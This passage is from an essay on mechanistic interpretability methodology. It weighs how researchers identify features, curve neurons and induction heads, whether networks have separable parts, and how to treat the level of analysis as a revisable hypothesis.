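Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, report something similar in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). They found that the curve neurons in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous *manifold*, a smooth shape in activation space. Their method is like an SAE, but it switches blocks of latents on or off together, so a block can represent a small subspace in which position also carries information. On artificial data built from known manifolds, the blocks explained 93 to 97 percent of the variation in each manifold, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary SAE. They generated those data to fit their method's assumptions, so the result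 can't show that real activations have this structure. The manifold doesn't make the earlier work wrong, since the ten neurons still respond to curves.

Induction heads that behave alike may also work differently. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has a second method besides the usual circuit. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Both kinds of head pass the test on random tokens, so they count as one object in an explanation of what they do, but as two in an explanation of how they do it.

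Describing the object more abstractly is risky because almost anything recurs if the description is vague enough. A recurring subspace, for example, should therefore capture more than a random subspace of the same size.

### Whether identification can come first

One could object that researchers can't identify an object before they explain it, because to test for it they must already assume something about what it does. When they test for induction heads, they assume that these heads copy exact tokens, which is why the translating head is a borderline case. Cammarata and colleagues likewise relied on the idea that their neuron detects curves when they decided that some of the hand labels were wrong.

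Every test makes assumptions, as the objection says, but a test doesn't have to assume the explanation in dispute. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by how they behave on repeated random tokens, and argued separately that these heads drive in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt could therefore use the same kind of test to find the heads and then show that the broader claim needed revising. If induction heads had been defined as "the heads responsible for in-context learning", this result would have meant that the real induction heads were somewhere else, and the dispute would have been about what to call an induction head.

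A definition of this kind can therefore be provisional. Researchers who treat a measure as a fallible way of finding something can discover that two measures of it disagree, as the loss difference and accuracy on tasks with examples can. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Taken strictly, this would rule out such a discovery, because the two measures would define different concepts from the start.

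Researchers' discoveries depend on the experiments available to them. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but a magnet shows that only one is magnetised. Two features or circuits can similarly pass for one, and telling them apart may take an experiment that nobody has tried.

### Whether networks have parts to find

Philosophers have also questioned whether a network has separable parts at all. In *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein holds that a mechanistic explanation divides a system into parts, identifies what each does, and shows how their interactions cause the behaviour. He argues that neural networks seem to be complex systems that resist such division, and that central examples of interpretability research don't provide mechanistic explanations.

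If he is right about a given network, "accept" may not be an option for any circuit in it, because the circuit's boundary would reflect the researcher's method rather than a real division in the network. Self-repair in GPT-2 small gives this view some support, since what a head does can depend on which other heads are working. The hand-built curve neurons are evidence against it, at least for the early layers of an image classifier, because Cammarata and colleagues could describe one part well enough to build a working approximation of it. Whether a network can be divided may therefore depend on the behaviour and the layer.

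In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. They say a good explanation has to match the model's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion, which a circuit can meet by giving the right answers even if it computes them differently from the model.

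However, matching the activations doesn't settle which objects to explain, because researchers can describe the same activations in terms of neurons, latents or positions in subspaces, and each description can match them equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that their approach depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise.

### Treating the object as a hypothesis

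Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave a promising result. They propose treating the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a revisable hypothesis, which researchers test by looking at neighbouring levels. If researchers find a selective neuron, they should check whether the other neurons still carry the information. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones.

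The next step is to distinguish information the network represents from information it uses. Even when intervening on a component shows that the network uses the information, researchers may not know what the component does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage the birds recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions, so its effect did not reliably show what the silenced region does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

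Researchers then work out how the components depend on one another. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a motor-planning area in one half of a mouse's brain, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. Evidently, either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown. Finally, researchers vary the conditions, see what stays the same, and reconsider whether they chose the right object. They may keep it, choose a more abstract one, or accept that several levels each capture part of the mechanism.

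The scheme fits the history of induction heads well, but it has no rule for when to stop. Hu and colleagues describe their principles as a process to repeat rather than a checklist, and say that one study may cover only some of them. They don't say how many conditions a researcher should vary or how similar the results have to be. A numerical cutoff, such as the proposed minimum Jaccard index of 0.8, would test only for recurrence, and a circuit that mixes two concepts can still pass.

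There may be no general stopping rule, because another experiment could always split an object or move it to a different level. More testing also takes time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons, but spent months. A more practical rule is to stop when answering the open questions about the object would no longer change the explanation. For example, the ten curve neurons are settled enough to explain how InceptionV1 builds circle detectors from curve detectors, whether or not they read from a single manifold, but not to explain why there are gaps between their orientations, because that answer may depend on the manifold. Similarly, the test on random tokens identifies induction heads well enough to study how a model repeats a phrase, but explaining how it learns a task from ten examples still requires finding out whether function-vector heads and symbolic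 induction heads are the same thing.
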